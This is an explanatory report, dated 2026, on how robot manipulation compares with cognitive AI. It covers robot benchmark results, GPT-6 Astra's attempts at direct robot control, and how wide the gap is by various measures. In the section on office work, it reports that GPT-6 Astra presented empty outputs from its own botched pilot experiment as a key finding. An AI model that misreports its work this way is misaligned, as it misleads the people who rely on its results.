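The table shows the position in January 2026. Physical Intelligence had announced its entries on December 22, three and a half months after the challenge. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, while Understanding AI credits it with 10. Ten is correct. Physical Intelligence showed 11 demonstrations but did not count the one in which the robot peeled an orange with a metal tool, because Holson had banned tools for that task. Holson later listed three of the original tasks as unclaimed, and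 two of the remaining twelve belong to IHMC Robotics and Sunday Robotics, which also leaves ten for Physical Intelligence.

One of the ten awards was generous. Holson had wanted to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's gripper and have it find the right one and turn it into position without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked up a key from a table. Holson accepted this but kept the harder version open as a challenge.

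A medal required one good video, so it does not mean the robot could do the task reliably. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%. It said the robots were often inconsistent, but also that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. The eight hours of data for the sock task contained 176 successful examples.

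*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a much worse result from Stanford University's AI Index, which found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. This doesn't contradict Physical Intelligence's 52%, since the tasks were different and the company had trained its model for each one.

There was little evidence that the robot's skills would transfer to new objects or settings. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different sock, or on a different table under different lighting, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

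A Toyota Research Institute study suggests that pretraining helps, as did Physical Intelligence's test of a model without robot pretraining. Across 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, a pretrained and fine-tuned model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, but a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers and the object bending, and the model can infer from this how hard the robot is pressing. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife pushing into the bread.

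In April 2026 the Chinese company RobotEra (Xingdong Era) announced that it had beaten Physical Intelligence on three of the tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that its robot had peeled an orange by hand, which would fill one of the gaps in the table. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives RobotEra's times as 1 minute 47 seconds for the orange, against Physical Intelligence's 2 minutes 46 seconds; 49 seconds for the key, against 66 seconds; and 64 seconds for the sock. RobotEra used 120 examples for the sock instead of 176. Machine Heart gives no success rates, so it isn't clear whether the robot was more reliable or only faster.

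### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson published 15 new challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some require speed, like catching a thrown egg or driving a nail flush with the wood. Others require fine finger work, like opening a granola bar or sorting a hand of playing cards while holding it. To win the gold medal for bedroom skills, a robot must put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes.

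Understanding AI's writer knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks by early September 2026, more than seven months later. Robots had done most of the tasks on the first list in half that time. Results from the World Humanoid Robot Games in August also suggest that at least one of the new tasks is hard. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids broke sprint records there but struggled to hammer nails.

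A lack of announcements is weak evidence, since companies may have had other priorities. But the tasks on the first list took little effort to attempt. Physical Intelligence said its entries were not a focused research project and that most of the work was collecting a few hours of data per task. If the same method worked for the harder tasks, someone would probably have tried it for the publicity.

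Several of the new tasks are also longer. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes Figure's January 2026 demonstration of its Helix 02 model, in which a humanoid walked around and handled objects for four minutes, completing 61 actions without human control. Figure's account doesn't include a success rate over repeated attempts, which would be the most useful number for a task of this kind. If each action succeeds with probability *p* and the robot can't recover from an error, it has a *pⁿ* chance of completing *n* actions in a row. At 99% per action, it would complete all 61 only 54% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need about 99.8% per action.

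Real robots recover from some errors, so the formula understates their chance of success, but it shows why a robot that is good at each step can be poor at the whole job. Long jobs also require the robot to remember what it has already done. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. It compresses what the robot has seen into text and can cover up to 15 minutes, according to Understanding AI. That is much shorter than a job such as rebuilding a car engine, which takes a mechanic many hours.

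### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on November 10, 2026, and called it the company's most capable. Parada had introduced the previous model less than four months earlier, in July.

The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Compared with an earlier model, success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean going from 40% to 80%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives three examples:

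| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off its hook and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

All three improved by more than 100%, the top of the company's range, so they are presumably among the best cases. Even so, the new model fails to sweep up the trash about half the time.

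Google DeepMind also tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in a sorted container. Another model kept track of the sequence while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reported a success rate of 96%.

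The setting of this result is more impressive than the 96% success rate. As 凤凰网 points out, the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. A rate of 96% could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. It is also unclear whether an attempt was one bracket or a whole container. If it was one bracket, a container of ten would be correct only about two-thirds of the time, and a factory would need someone to check every container.

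### Learning from a single demonstration

On August 20, 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration. Within about two weeks, Skild AI said its S1 model could learn tasks up to ten minutes long from one video. Both claims come from the companies, and the newsletter Understanding AI, which reported them, gives no success rate or speed for either. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, calls Generalist's model GEN-1.5 and says it can train robots within seconds on simple tasks such as folding laundry.

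If the claims hold up for a wide range of tasks, they would be more important than any single result in this section. Teaching a robot occasional jobs would be worthwhile if it needed only one demonstration instead of the 176 examples used for the sock. But "new task" can mean different things. Florence told Understanding AI that for Generalist a change of background was basically "solved". He was less sure about a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper and is then given a backpack with buckles.

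Generalist has also shown its robot copying a small Lego structure that a person has just built, without task-specific programming. Generalist AI's *The Robots Build Now, Too* explains that the robot must place bricks to within less than a millimeter and press at the moment the studs line up. This is a step toward the much bigger task that AI researchers made forecasts about in 2016, which was building any Lego set on sale from its printed instructions.

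### Where reliability ends

The manual jobs that robots do reliably tend to involve repeating one kind of movement in a place arranged for the robot, as Vulcan, Stretch and DYNA's towel folder do. Their mistakes are usually easy to fix, because a person can pick up a dropped item or refold a towel. Understanding AI found the same pattern in humanoid deployments, where companies pick tasks that vary too much for traditional automation but not too much for current AI. In a substantial share of these deployments, the robots move rigid objects, turn packages, pack boxes or fold clothes.

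Outside such settings, success rates range from about 50% for the Robot Olympics to 95% for T-shirts and for the packages in Figure's video. Nearly all of these numbers come from companies selling robots or raising money, and they usually measure performance on the objects and in the places used for training. Physical Intelligence's work in unfamiliar homes is an important exception. A couple of companies said they would start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026, and Understanding AI's writer expected some of the robots to rely heavily on teleoperation.

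By February 2026, nobody had publicly attempted to have a robot wire up a complete PC or cook a whole recipe, and no robot had taken a full trash bag out of its bin and tied it shut. None of these jobs needs a movement far beyond what robots have already shown, but each combines many different movements and involves parts that vary slightly each time. The same is true of much of the work that electricians, mechanics and cooks do.

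## Can general-purpose language models control robots?

Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have been able to control robots, but only slowly and on simple tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells mainly for work on a computer, can use a robot's cameras and direct its arms without fine-tuning for the task. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, it had a higher average success rate than 40 models built for robots. It still failed more than three-quarters of the time, and it did worst on tasks that need precision.

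### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Researchers were using language models in robotics before ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a system Google researchers released in April 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, but other software had to move the arm. The next year, Google researchers trained a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. This model, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), and it could output gripper positions itself.

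Language models without robot training were poor at controlling robots until 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that leading models completed 0 to 5.5% of the tasks in LIBERO-40, a simulated benchmark (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*).

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for computer use, programming, science and cybersecurity, but none for robotics. Astra did score much higher than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two spatial skills. It scored 92.7% on locating items on a screen, up from 76.9%, and 95.9% on computer-aided design, up from 83.3%.

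OpenAI's videos of Astra building 3D models led people to try it on robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted paintings of the Golden Gate Bridge that Astra had made with a cheap robot arm. The paintings improved over five attempts. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" for robotics yet but had "kind of shocked people".

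Zhang and colleagues then compared Astra with two other language models, giving all three the same instructions and software. On RoboDojo, Astra's average success rate was 22.5%, against 0.9% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for DeepSeek-Flash, which had fewer attempts. The software around the model therefore can't explain Astra's result.

### From camera images to joint movements

At the start of each attempt, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a written description of the robot, the instruction, and an explanation of how the benchmark scores the task. The model then worked in a loop:

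1. The model receives images from three cameras, one at the robot's head and one on each wrist. It also receives the position, angle and opening of each gripper as numbers.
2. It reasons about the images and outputs a target for one or both grippers, with a short note explaining the move. It has no depth sensor, so it must judge distances from ordinary pictures.
3. Conventional software checks the target, calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there, plans a path and moves the arm. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
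4. New images come back, along with the distance by which the gripper missed its target. The model then chooses its next move.

The model could repeat this loop up to 100 times. In several tests where the researchers deliberately disturbed the cameras or the movements, picking up a pair of scissors took 14 to 19 rounds. In one of these tests, Astra closed the gripper and lifted the scissors a few millimeters to check its hold before raising them off the table.

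A VLA outputs a movement as a dense series of small steps, whereas Astra chooses a few points along the path and the software fills in the rest. Astra's method is enough for moving a block, but it is less suitable when the robot has to adjust its force or direction continuously.

### Five ways to connect the model to the robot

In the loop described above, called direct control, the language model chooses every target. It can instead write a control program in advance, choose from a library of ready-made skills, share control with a VLA, or copy a demonstration included in its prompt. The choice matters, and *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude models' performance on robot tasks depended strongly on how the researchers had connected them to the robot.

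Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared the first three methods on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. In the simpler test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to pick the named object from three and put it into the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

| Method | What Astra did | Simpler test | Harder test |
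|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chose movements from camera images | Not reported | 90% |
| Writing code | Wrote a program that located objects and planned paths | 60% | 30% |
| Choosing skills | Selected preset motions from text descriptions | 25% | Not reported |

The program was good at finding the right object because it used a separate image-recognition model. But it failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, since a program can handle only the cases it was written for. With direct control, Astra could look at the clamp and adjust. The difference between 90% and 30% is too large to be luck, even with 20 scenes. But one engineer built the program in a couple of evenings, so more work might have narrowed the gap.

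The main test of shared control is *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the Chinese robot company Galbot. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 proposed a sequence of 50 small movements, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first part of the sequence or replaced it with a short correction. On ten RoboDojo tasks, 86% of the movements came from π0.5 and 14% from Astra. The pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%), compared with 13 (26%) for Astra alone. The published success rate for π0.5 alone on those tasks was about 16%.

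Demonstrations in the prompt did not help. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one worked example of each task, recorded with the objects in different positions, and compared 340 attempts with the same 340 without an example. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. The first drop could just about be chance, since 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. With the written description, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a difference too large to be chance.

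One possible reason is that Astra copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new scene. Another is that it could already plan the task and an example couldn't make its movements more precise. Other groups are trying richer versions of the method. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes one, RoboICL, that combines demonstrations with a lasting memory of the robot's own interactions.

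### Which RoboDojo score is which?

Published RoboDojo results for Astra range from 13% to 48%, mainly because they cover different tasks and methods. RoboDojo also reports both a success rate and a "score", which gives partial credit, as task progress does.

| Astra's result | Tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% success, score 29.0 | All 42 simulated tasks, 50 attempts each | Direct control |
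| 22.9% success | 34 simulated tasks, 10 attempts each | Direct control |
| 17.9% success | The same 34 tasks | Direct control with a demonstration in images |
| 12.9% success | The same 34 tasks | Direct control with a demonstration in text |
| 26% success, score 37.8 | 10 simulated tasks, 5 attempts each | Direct control |
| 48% success, score 62.6 | The same 10 tasks | Control shared with π0.5 |

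Only the first row can be compared with RoboDojo's public leaderboard. Astra has no official result on the benchmark's separate real-robot track because Zhang and colleagues stopped those tests early.

On all 42 tasks, Astra's nearest competitor was DM0.5, a VLA with an average success rate of 19.3%. The average hides large differences between the five categories of task:

| Category | Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the 40 robot models |
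|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Without the last category, DM0.5 would have ranked first, with 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. Williams wrote on October 1 that Astra had topped the benchmark only "briefly".

The results for single tasks are even more lopsided. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot model reached 5%. But it never completed a game of tic-tac-toe, which the best robot model did 59% of the time. In a mahjong task, Astra selected the correct tile in at least one attempt but never finished the task, which the best robot model completed 90% of the time. Astra can surely state the rules of tic-tac-toe, so it is much like the chess computers of Moravec's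 day, which needed a person to move the pieces.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Unlike Astra, the version of π0.5 released for RoboDojo had been fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks. But Astra received a written explanation of each task and its scoring, which the robot models did not.

### Unfamiliar tasks

The robot models lose their advantage when nobody has trained them on the test tasks. The Galbot Team used ten of the 120 simulated tasks in the RoboLab-120 benchmark. Most involved using one arm to put a named object in a particular place, and the others involved stacking blocks or turning a mug. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 each for π0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, and 17 for DreamZero, a world action model, which predicts future images and robot movements together. When Astra shared control with π0.5, it succeeded in 46 attempts, so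 the VLA's suggestions didn't help here.

The 98% result is striking, but it applies to ten fairly simple tasks and is not a score for the full benchmark.

A third set of tests used a simulated robot with a wheeled base and one arm. The Galbot Team chose 15 household tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark and sorted them by whether π0.5 had trained on them. Each percentage below comes from 25 attempts.

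| Type of task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in π0.5's training data | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Multi-step, in π0.5's training data | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Multi-step, new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Astra had no task-specific training for either group of multi-step tasks, so its rise from 16% to 56% on the new group suggests that those tasks were easier. π0.5 scored only 4% on them even though they were apparently easier. Rivière and Denain identified transfer to new settings as the main bottleneck for robots, and these results suggest that a general-purpose model transfers better than at least one well-known VLA.

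Sharing control can also make a robot fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. π0.5 alone completed a coffee-mug task in three of five attempts, but neither version with Astra completed it. Astra often detected that something had gone wrong but could not fix it.

### Fingers and balance

Astra did much worse when the robot had fingers instead of a simple gripper. The Galbot Team tested it with humanlike hands on ten simulated tasks, such as hanging up a mug and standing an egg upright. Astra alone averaged 17 out of 100 points for progress. π0.5, after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, averaged 44, and the two together averaged 62.

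The clearest failure was in turning an object within the hand to match a target orientation that kept rotating. The comparison was with controllers that had learned each task by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

| Task | Astra | Task-specific controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a cylinder: share of time on target | 0.5% | 76.9% |
| Rotating a block: share of time on target | 4.4% | 63.5% |
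| Moving a cylinder to a set position | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Moving and rotating a cylinder together | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Astra held the block firmly and never dropped it, but hardly turned it. Turning an object in the hand requires letting go with some fingers while the others keep hold, and being able to describe this is evidently not enough to do it.

Balance was another weakness. The Galbot Team asked Astra to generate the whole-body movements of a humanoid walking through an obstacle course, which required 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for every half-second of motion. The humanoid fell on the first attempt. On the next three it stayed upright but barely moved forward, and on the fifth it covered less than four meters without reaching the obstacles. A specialized motion planner finished the course in 13 seconds.

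Astra does far better when another model, a pretrained controller, keeps the robot balanced. With this help, it succeeded in 50 of 60 simulated humanoid tasks that included picking things up and handing them over. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at a tabletop task, but only 7 of 10 when the robot had to move around to pick things up and put them down. The controller produced the body's movements, so these scores don't measure Astra's own ability to balance.

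### Delay, cost and damage

Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to choose its next move. On the obstacle course, it took an average of 40 seconds per decision, and its final attempt required 250 decisions, or nearly three hours of computing, to produce 30 seconds of motion. The simulation paused while Astra worked, but a real robot that was tipping over would keep falling.

Each attempt is also expensive. Toropov paid about $5 every time Astra tried to put an object in a container. On RoboDojo, the Galbot Team's token counts suggest that direct control cost about $6.70 per attempt, or $26 per success, for new input and output at OpenAI's launch prices. The same calculation for shared control gives about $4.50 per attempt, or $9.40 per success. These estimates exclude the text and images that Astra reread from a cache, which made up over 97% of all tokens and which OpenAI charges for at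 a separate rate.

Prices may fall quickly, but they would have to fall a long way from $5 per item to be practical in a warehouse, where a worker moves hundreds of items an hour.

Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robots after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and broke equipment, though nobody was hurt. They thought it interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out. The software that converts Astra's targets into joint movements does not guarantee a collision-free path. In one simulated attempt to build a tower, the arm knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

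### Why does it work at all?

The tests with disturbed cameras and movements offer some support for the interpretation that cognitive ability carries over to physical tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose eight scenes in which Astra could already pick up the right object. It still succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, and in four when they reversed the direction of every coordinate axis. In one of those four, Astra identified that it had estimated forward and back the wrong way round, and changed course. Memorized movements alone seem unlikely to explain that correction, but the researchers caution that the tests don't isolate how Astra recovered.

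In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller, open-weight Qwen models on 50 simulated tasks. Letting the smallest model reason before acting raised its success rate from 3.2% to 8.2%. π0.5's success rate was 1.4% on these tasks, which were new to it.

However, general ability can't be the whole explanation. In the same study, a Qwen model more than forty times larger scored only 9.0% with reasoning. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the two spatial skills, but by OpenAI's own figures it scored only slightly higher on a broad index of AI ability, at 61.2 against 60.9. If cognitive ability does carry over, the part that matters is probably spatial understanding rather than skill at mathematics or programming.

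The tests may also reward planning more than dexterity. That would explain much of why Astra does best when the hard part is working out which object goes where, and falls behind when the hard part is inserting, pouring or turning something. Its result on a task called "push T" fits this explanation less well, because pushing an object into place requires controlling contact. Astra completed the task in 60% of attempts, while the best robot model managed less than 1%. However, the contact is simple, and the model can take its time correcting each push.

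A third possibility is that OpenAI trained Astra on something relevant, such as recordings of robots. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure prepared under European rules, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. It does not mention robot data, and OpenAI left the form's box for other kinds of data unticked.

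That does not rule out robot data, because a robot demonstration consists of video and numbers, which a company could count as video and text. OpenAI also says that it obtained private datasets from third parties covering "a diverse set of domains", and that it and its vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, which it does not list. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that the company used about 100 people to record demonstrations by teleoperation. This report is second-hand and does not show that the recordings were used to train Astra.

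Robot data would help. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on 5,310 hours of it, mixed with general questions about images, and the model's success rate rose to 17.8%. But Qwen models without this training could still do a little manipulation. Astra most likely succeeded because it understands space better and was tested on tasks where that helps. Only OpenAI can say how much robot data contributed.

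### Are specialized robot models still needed?

Researchers disagree about whether models like Astra will replace VLAs. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would "just take over everything". Shen thinks it is too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed.

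For now, the sceptics have the better case. Astra's most impressive results come from simulations or from moving objects between containers. Companies that already use robots need thousands of successes in a row at a low price, and DYNA's towel folder and Amazon's Vulcan are much closer to that. Specialized training is also still the only method that has worked for turning objects in the fingers or keeping a humanoid upright.

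But the VLAs' failures on unfamiliar tasks are a serious problem for companies that sell them as general-purpose. A VLA that needs new data for every chore competes with a model that can at least attempt the chore straight away. Physical Intelligence's model without robot pretraining failed at the Robot Olympics, which looked like strong evidence that robots need robot data. That result now seems to depend partly on the starting language model.

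The two kinds of model may also merge. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to output short commands, such as moving five centimeters to one side, while still describing its progress and choosing its next step in words. Their model has 9 billion parameters and runs on one chip. It can plan the next movement while the robot is making the current one, which cut the share of time the robot stood idle from 35% to 7%. The model is much faster than Astra, but it still fails at more than four-fifths of the tasks.

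## Has the gap narrowed since 2015?

On most comparisons, the gap in capability is wider than it was in 2015. Robots have improved a great deal, but over the same years cognitive AI went from labelling photographs to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Robots may now trail by fewer years than they did, though the evidence for that is thin. Robots have improved faster if one counts successes, but cognitive AI has usually improved faster if one counts failures.

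### Milestones from 2015 to 2024

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, transformed image recognition in 2012 and then spread to games, language and robots. The table compares some of the best-known cognitive results with robot manipulation results from about the same time. Most of the numbers come from the systems' developers.

| Period | Cognitive milestone | Manual milestone |
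|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Microsoft's ResNet labelled photographs with an error rate of 3.6%, against roughly 5% for a practised person | The winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge took 10 of 12 requested items off a shelf in 20 minutes |
| 2016 to 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one | OpenAI's robot hand turned a block to a median of 13 target positions in a row (2018), then solved a fully scrambled Rubik's Cube in 20% of attempts (2019) |
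| 2020 to 2022 | GPT-3 wrote news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time | Google's RT-1 had a success rate of 97% on instructions it had trained on |
| 2023 | GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the US bar exam, a clear pass | ALOHA, a low-cost pair of arms, did fine tasks such as slotting in a battery with 80% to 90% success; Google's RT-2 had a success rate of 62% in unfamiliar situations |
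| 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver medal | Physical Intelligence trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data |

By 2016 a machine had beaten one of the best human players at Go, but no result in the manual column comes close to an ordinary worker's performance. A robot that moves ten items in 20 minutes is working at a rate of 30 an hour, while a warehouse worker moves hundreds.

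The success rates for manipulation don't rise steadily, because each one comes from a different set of tasks. RT-1's 97% was for familiar instructions. In Google's later tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-1 succeeded 32% of the time and RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time.

Robots did come to handle a wider range of tasks, with less engineering for each, but a success rate on one task doesn't measure that progress. The teams at the 2015 challenge built whole systems for one contest. Eight years later, ALOHA could learn a task from about ten minutes of demonstrations, and by 2024 π0 was a single model that developers could adapt to many tasks and several kinds of robot.

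### The cognitive record in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September 2026. In November, AI helped to prove a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a machine-checked version of the hypothesis's generalized form.

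For software, the standard measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes on tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the best horizons at around 100 minutes. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. If the faster pace has held since mid-2025, the best horizon is now about 25 hours, or three working days.

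That doesn't mean AI can do any three-day job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human completion times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, rather than experienced employees.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR based this estimate on 11 weeks of work, in which it reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

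The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure.

### Office work and eyesight

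The same models still fall short at ordinary professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would accept work only if it met all of them.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. But Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

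Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round, which was still below the standard.

The other weak spot is perception, which was half of Moravec's original claim. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 sets of four close variants, and asked each model every question six times. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

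On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Individual people averaged 90.8% on the first question of each family, so the best models now make fewer mistakes than a typical volunteer. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

More reasoning did little to improve performance on visual tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 points on visual ones. The score is the chance that the model answers all four variants of a question correctly four times each.

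Extra attempts barely helped the best model either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly with one attempt and 97.9% correctly at least once in four attempts, so it was getting almost all the same questions wrong each time. Repeated errors are worse for a robot than occasional ones, because a camera image that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again.

Kelly and colleagues also ran a test close to the one Narayanan proposed for the paradox. They compared human and model accuracy across 19 types of question and found a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models.

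This correlation appears to support Moravec strongly, though the selection effect that Narayanan describes may explain some of it, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had missed. In the final set, questions that all four volunteers solved were no easier for models than questions that only three solved.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) took more care on this point because it aimed to establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions. The perceptual half of the paradox therefore still holds, though perhaps not for long. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 73.9% for reliability on Kelly and colleagues' vision questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% less than three months later.

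### The level gap depends on the standard

The data for the level gap are mostly recent snapshots that use different standards. McKinsey's estimate for late 2025 covers what technology could do in principle. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the AI Index, found that AI agents fail about one attempt in three, and Ticong cites the same index for robots' 88% failure rate at household tasks. These failure rates are only a rough guide to the share of tasks done at human level.

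Epoch AI's two assessments apply a stricter standard, that the work be good enough to use. AI did not meet it on any of Epoch's own cognitive assignments. Of 11 manipulation tasks, Rivière and Denain placed one in commercial production, three at the laboratory stage and seven below that.

| Standard | Cognitive | Manual | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically possible, as a share of US working hours (McKinsey, late 2025) | 68% | 37% | About 30 points |
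| Successful attempts (AI Index, 2026) | About 67% | About 12% | About 55 points |
| Tasks met from the AI researchers' surveys (December 2026) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 | About 83 points |
| Good enough to use in place of a person's work (Epoch AI, 2026) | None | 1 of 11 | About −9 points |

The task lists are so short that a single task can reverse the result in the last row. Restoring the charting task that Epoch removed, for example, would put cognitive AI ahead again. The comparison also favors robots, because Epoch's office assignments are among the hardest cognitive work anyone has tested, while warehouse picking is the manual job that robots do best.

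Only the survey tasks allow a comparison over time. In 2015 machines could do none of the nine, so the gap was zero, partly because the surveys asked about things AI couldn't do yet. The gap has since grown to about 83 points because machines managed the cognitive tasks first, an order that the selection of tasks did not require.

The gap will probably shrink from now on when measured by any fixed list of tests, because some cognitive scores are already close to their maximum. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported when GPT-6 Astra launched that it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles.

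### Time lags between matched tasks

In chess and in the example of the olympiad answer written in pencil, a computer could do the thinking but still needed a person for the physical task. Physical Intelligence gives another example, AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players but couldn't move the stones.

The pairs below give a rough estimate of the gap in years. The start dates are approximate because it is hard to say when a program could first do something well.

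| Thinking | Handling | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the moves that solve any Rubik's Cube, early 1990s | Turning the faces with a humanlike hand, 2019, in 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles | Over 25 years |
| Naming the object in a photograph, 2015 | Picking varied objects from warehouse shelves in paid use, about 2025 | About 10 years |
| Writing passable instructions for washing a greasy pan, 2020 | Washing one, December 2025, in a demonstration | About 5 years |
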